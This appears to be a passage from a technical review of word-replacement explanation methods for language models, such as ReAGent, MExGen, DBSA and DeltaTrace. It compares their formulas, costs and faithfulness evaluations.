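Changing the infiller moved the ROC-AUC by up to 0.11, more than LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients on any dataset. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) had already raised the concern that opaque text generators affect the quality of explanations, and its experiments support this.

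There are good reasons to include texts from both classes. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) extend LIME with generated images. They want samples that are realistic, close to the original and varied enough to reach different classes. They acknowledge that these aims conflict and that biased samples give a skewed view of the model. They also write that their method explains the model and the data distribution together. If an infiller follows instructions about labels, the explanation also reflects what the infiller has learned about which words usually decide the label.

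That knowledge is a particular problem when the test measures agreement with people. A language model that can identify which word to change to make a review negative can also identify which word people would mark. The classifier still provides every output, so LIME-LLM cannot give a high score to a word if changing it never affects the classification. But the language model can concentrate its replacements on the expected words and leave an unexpected shortcut untested. Explaining a classifier built to rely on words people consider irrelevant would test this. If the scores still matched the human highlights, the agreement would have to come from the language model.

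## Explaining generative language models by replacing prompt words, 2024 to 2026

A generative language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats. The formulas for OLM and IM apply unchanged to a single next token if it is treated as the class. Whole responses are harder to explain because they can have hundreds of tokens, prompts are often long, and each run of a large model takes a lot of computation.

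### Scoring a whole response

A common approach is to keep the model's original response fixed and measure how probable it is after a change to the prompt. One run on the altered prompt and the fixed response gives the probability of every response token, given the tokens before it. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the logarithms of these probabilities:

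score(response) = (1/ℓ) × Σ over t of log p(response token t | prompt, earlier response tokens)

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the response.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, leave-one-out deletion needs about 1,000 model runs. OLM would need up to 100,000, and IM would need about 791,000 if BERT left as many candidates per token as it did on film reviews.

Long responses also tighten IM's limit on the scores of predictable words, a limit that deletion does not have. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, even with the original prompt. As this probability approaches 0, the largest possible IM score approaches log₂(1/q), where q is BERT's probability for the original word. A word with q = 0.81 therefore cannot score above about 0.3 bits, even if the model would write something completely different without that word.

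Keeping the response fixed causes another problem. Suppose a prompt mentions Tennessee and the model writes "The trip is to Tennessee, so the city is Nashville." Replacing "Tennessee" in the prompt may hardly lower the probability of "Nashville", because the response still contains "Tennessee". Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* with FlashTrace, which traces importance from the answer to the reasoning tokens and from there to the prompt.

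In one respect, generative models suit marginalization better than classifiers do. A model that predicts text from left to right already defines a probability for every text, so it could supply its own replacement distribution. For a candidate v with known words on its left and right,

p(v | left, right) is proportional to p(v | left) × p(right | left, v)

Running the model once with v in the gap gives both the last factor and the probability of the response. Both factors in the marginalization identity would then come from one joint distribution, whereas BERT and a separate classifier are two different models. This would still take one run per candidate, and the probabilities might be less reliable in a chat model whose later training covered only answers and not prompts.

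### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use RoBERTa to explain one next token at a time. Their method changes many prompt tokens at once and gradually works out which ones matter:

1. Give every prompt token a random starting score.
2. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores with RoBERTa's predictions. If the target token is still among the explained model's three most probable next tokens, stop.
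3. Otherwise, go back to the original prompt, choose 30% of its tokens at random and replace those with RoBERTa's predictions.
4. Compute Δ, the probability of the target token with the original prompt minus its probability with the altered one.
5. Add ln((1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ)) to the score of each replaced token, subtract the same amount from every other score, and return to step 2.

At the end, a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Zhao and Shan average the results of three runs with different random seeds.

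Suppose the replacements lower the probability of "Nashville" from 0.6 to 0.1. Then Δ is 0.5, each replaced token gains 1.10 and every other token loses 1.10. After the softmax, this one round multiplies each replaced token's importance relative to the others by nine. Over later rounds, unimportant tokens that happened to be in the same batch lose this advantage.

The stopping rule is fairly lenient, because the target only has to stay in the top three. It can also accept poor scores, because if "Tennessee" wrongly has a low score, RoBERTa may replace it with the same word. The paper's description of its experiments also mentions replacing five unimportant tokens instead of 70%, which would be an easier check on most of its prompts.

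Like marginalization, ReAGent combines many altered prompts, each with one replacement per gap. However, its formula appears to draw replacements uniformly from a set of RoBERTa's predictions. If so, an unlikely prediction in that set counts as much as the most likely one, and the result is not an average weighted by RoBERTa's probabilities.

### Results on short prompts

Zhao and Shan explained six models from the GPT and OPT families, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on three tasks. The models had to complete a word pair such as Japan and Tokyo with an irrelevant sentence between the two words, answer "why" questions about short stories, and continue biographies from Wikipedia. The prompts averaged only 35 to 50 tokens.

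They used two measures of faithfulness, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Soft-NC randomly sets parts of the token embeddings to zero, zeroing more for tokens with higher scores, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. Soft-NS zeroes more for tokens with lower scores and measures how close the probabilities stay to the originals. Both compare the full set of next-token probabilities because the target token's probability often fell almost to zero after any change. Each reported value is the logarithm of the measure's ratio to its value for random scores, so 0 means no better than random and higher is better.

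ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons with seven other methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and three based on attention. On the word pairs, its Soft-NC was 5.40, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients. Its lead was less consistent for individual models and tasks. For example, on biographies with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, LIME had a Soft-NC of 5.79 and ReAGent 2.93. The comparisons did not include leave-one-out deletion, and neither did the original evaluation of IM.

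### RoBERTa's words against random words

An appendix to *ReAGent* compares RoBERTa's predictions with random tokens from the vocabulary and random tokens of the same part of speech. Each cell lists the three in that order:

| Model | Average rounds | Soft-NC | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 354M | 244 / 4,041 / 2,154 | 2.27 / 5.58 / 2.03 | 2.36 / 1.95 / 1.35 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 239 / 4,379 / 2,434 | 5.11 / 8.17 / 3.42 | 1.22 / 1.34 / 0.04 |
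| GPT-J, 6B | 364 / 3,126 / 2,105 | 2.74 / 6.91 / 3.22 | 1.59 / 0.94 / 1.76 |
| OPT, 350M | 108 / 3,776 / 1,554 | 3.14 / 3.95 / 1.72 | 1.48 / 1.53 / 2.06 |
| OPT, 1.3B | 265 / 4,291 / 2,642 | 4.66 / 7.51 / 3.31 | 0.81 / 1.14 / 0.87 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 259 / 4,878 / 2,810 | 7.49 / 9.43 / 4.73 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 1.83 |

RoBERTa's clear advantage is speed, since it needed a few hundred rounds on average and the alternatives needed thousands. Zhao and Shan conclude that the alternatives are not consistently more faithful, and elsewhere write that they perform poorly. That is fair for words of the same part of speech, which scored higher than RoBERTa in five of the twelve comparisons. But random tokens had a higher Soft-NC than RoBERTa on all six models and a higher Soft-NS on four, though some of the Soft-NS differences are tiny.

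This does not establish that random words give better explanations, because Soft-NC depends on how concentrated the scores are as well as on which tokens rank highest. Since the scores add up to 1, the test as described removes one token's worth of embedding in total. Scores spread evenly over 36 tokens would remove about 3% of each embedding, while scores concentrated on one token would remove its entire embedding. Every round adds to the running totals, and the softmax turns larger differences between totals into more concentrated scores. Random replacement ran about 17 times as many rounds, so it may have gained from concentration alone.

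The test may also favour random words because partly erased embeddings and prompts full of random words are both unfamiliar inputs. Soft-NC also varies considerably, ranging from 1.48 to 4.01 for the smallest GPT-2 across settings of ReAGent with RoBERTa.

The number of rounds does not measure quality either, because it depends on a stopping rule that uses the same kind of replacement. When random words fill 70% of a prompt, the text is mostly nonsense, and the target token may drop out of the top three even if the scores are good. RoBERTa keeps the text coherent and sometimes restores the original words, so the rule is easier to satisfy.

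### Words, phrases and sentences

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the computation needed for long prompts with MExGen, a framework that scores whole sentences first and then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. In their summarization experiments, it divided at most three sentences into phrases of up to ten words. For questions about a paragraph, it divided one sentence into words.

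One version of MExGen, called C-LIME, fits a linear model as LIME does, but uses about ten altered prompts per unit and changes at most three units at a time. Scoring 500 words individually would take 5,000 runs, while scoring the same text as 25 sentences would take 250. Splitting three of those sentences into five phrases each gives 37 units, which would take another 370 runs.

Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. For these models, MExGen generates a new response to each altered prompt and measures its similarity to the original response, for example by matching the vectors of their tokens. Even if a model returns probabilities for its few most probable tokens, these may not be enough to compute the log-probability score, because an altered prompt can make the original response's tokens too improbable to be among them.

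MExGen can fill the gaps with either a fixed value or a language model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried masking words and letting BERT replace them, but saw no measurable benefit over a fixed value such as an empty string. They say this agrees with the mixed results of Pham and colleagues. They report no figures for this comparison, and their main test removes text, which would favour plain removal if they used it here. Even so, the finding extends the doubts about infilling from classifiers to models that write text.

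The choice of unit may matter more than the choice of replacement. Cutting one word often breaks a sentence, but cutting a whole sentence usually leaves fluent text, so there is less for infilling to repair. BERT is also poorly suited to replacing whole sentences, since it would have to generate each one with a preset number of tokens.

### Shifts in the distribution of answers

Comparing two written responses has a further problem. A model that chooses its words at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a new response doesn't prove that the altered word mattered. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare many responses instead. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), needs only the model's text:

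1. Sample a set of answers to the original prompt. The published code uses 40 by default.
2. Replace one token with a word of similar meaning and sample another set.
3. Convert every answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
4. Measure the difference between the two sets with the energy distance.
5. Shuffle the answers between the sets hundreds of times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference this large.

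The energy distance is 2A − B − C, where A is the average distance between answers from different sets, and B and C are the average distances within each set. If A is 0.30, B is 0.20 and C is 0.22, the energy distance is 0.18. If the replacement has no effect, all three averages are about equal and the energy distance is close to 0. A prompt with 60 different tokens and one replacement for each requires 2,440 answers.

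DBSA is meant to replace a token with its nearest neighbours in meaning, though in practice GPT-4 supplied synonyms. Synonyms depend on the original word, whereas BERT proposes replacements from the context alone. DBSA might replace "masterpiece" with "classic", but it would not use "failure", even if that word fits the sentence well.

DBSA therefore measures sensitivity to wording, not how much the model relies on a word. In one example, a patient's description includes "pitting edema". The word "edema" could be essential to the diagnosis and still score near zero, because replacing it with "swelling" barely changes the meaning. None of the five highest-scoring words in this example had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model is stable, but it doesn't mean that the model ignored those words.

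Using synonyms avoids IM's near-zero scores for predictable words such as "hot" in "hot air balloons", because the original word is never among the replacements. However, it can produce unusual phrases such as "warm air balloons". Synonyms also differ in how close they are to the original word. The formal definition of sensitivity divides by the size of the change, but the published algorithm does not, so words with only distant synonyms may score higher.

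Rauba and colleagues give illustrative examples and test their method's settings, but they do not compare it with other methods. They find little agreement between the word importance rankings for different models, with a rank correlation of only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They interpret this as a difference between the models, but random variation in the answers could also lower the correlation.

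### Fixed tokens in 2026

Several methods published in 2026 still insert one preset token or its embedding. The explanations given for this choice are brief, but in each case averaging over likely words would add a great deal of computation.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied how 50 open models react to small changes in formatting, such as "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". They split the log-odds of the correct answer into the effects of word combinations. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the joint effect of the two words is

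v(both words) − v("green" alone) − v("hand" alone) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds when the model receives only the stated words and a mask token hides the rest. One of their questions has 13 words, including the answer options, so covering every combination takes 2¹³ = 8,192 runs. Averaging over 100 completions of each would take about 819,000.

The researchers chose a [MASK] token for each model, citing common practice and earlier work. Unlike the models with masked training described earlier, these models do not normally learn to treat the token as missing information. All but one of the 8,192 inputs contain it. The study found that 60% to 80% of the strong effects were unstable under a change of format, even when the answer stayed the same. Some of this instability may come from how the models respond to the mask token rather than from how they use the words.

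Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, compare the importance of images and text with a method called VTRACE, which measures how far the log-probability of a response falls when the padding embedding replaces the image, the text or both. If the falls are 6, 10 and 12 respectively, the image's share is (6 + 12 − 10) / 2 = 4 and the text's share is 8, so VTRACE scales the token scores to give the image a third of the total. Yuan and colleagues treat the fall as the contribution of the removed input and do not argue for padding over other replacements. Averaging over replacements would be especially hard here because it would require plausible substitutes for an entire image.

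*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces all the prompt tokens under study at once with the end-of-text token, then divides the change in the response's log-probability among them. Two forward runs and one backward pass give scores for all these tokens that add up to the measured change. The method needs a reference prompt of the same length, and the end-of-text token provides one without a second model. Liang and colleagues do not argue that this token is a better reference than likely words. Someone could sample several plausible prompts and average the resulting scores, but would have to repeat most of the calculation for each prompt.

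In an appendix, they do average over alternatives, but over actions instead of words. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is its expected reward minus the average expected reward of the actions the system might have taken. The OLM score has the same form, with the word as the action, the classifier's probability as the reward, and BERT's predictions as the probabilities of the alternative actions.

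### ReAGent on longer tasks

DeltaTrace and VTRACE were both compared with ReAGent by their developers. In the VTRACE tests, ReAGent had the lowest result of eight methods on all six benchmarks when the highest-scored image and text tokens were restored first. This is weak evidence about word replacement, because RoBERTa cannot generate replacement image patches, and the test itself hides text with padding and images with blurring.

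The more relevant DeltaTrace comparison used Qwen3-8B on 13 sets of text problems, including finding facts among distractors, following chains of variables and solving mathematical problems. The main test masks the highest-scored tokens with the end-of-text token and measures how quickly the response becomes less probable. On 12 of the 13 sets, ReAGent did worse than a simple method that masks parts of the prompt separately. Because that method and the test both mask tokens, this result alone does not settle which method is better.

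Liang and colleagues also checked how much of the annotated evidence appeared among the highest-scored tokens, which involves no masking during the test:

| Task | Share of tokens selected | ReAGent | Separate masking | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values for two keys | 10% | 24.4% | 39.1% | 67.2% |
| Find the values for eight keys | 10% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Follow a chain of two variable assignments | 10% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 93.8% |
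| Follow a chain of ten variable assignments | 30% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 90.5% |

Of the 11 sets with annotated evidence, ReAGent found less of the evidence than separate masking on nine, the same amount on one and more on one. Several of the differences are small, and neither method did well. With eight keys, both found far less than the roughly 10% that a random selection would find.

Replacing 30% of the prompt at once may be part of the reason. If an answer depends on ten tokens, all ten remain in only about 3% of ReAGent's altered prompts. The probability of the answer therefore falls in almost every round, and each round gives little information about which tokens caused the fall. The comparison thus tests ReAGent's sampling procedure together with its replacement words. Running the same procedure with RoBERTa's words and with a fixed token would separate their effects.
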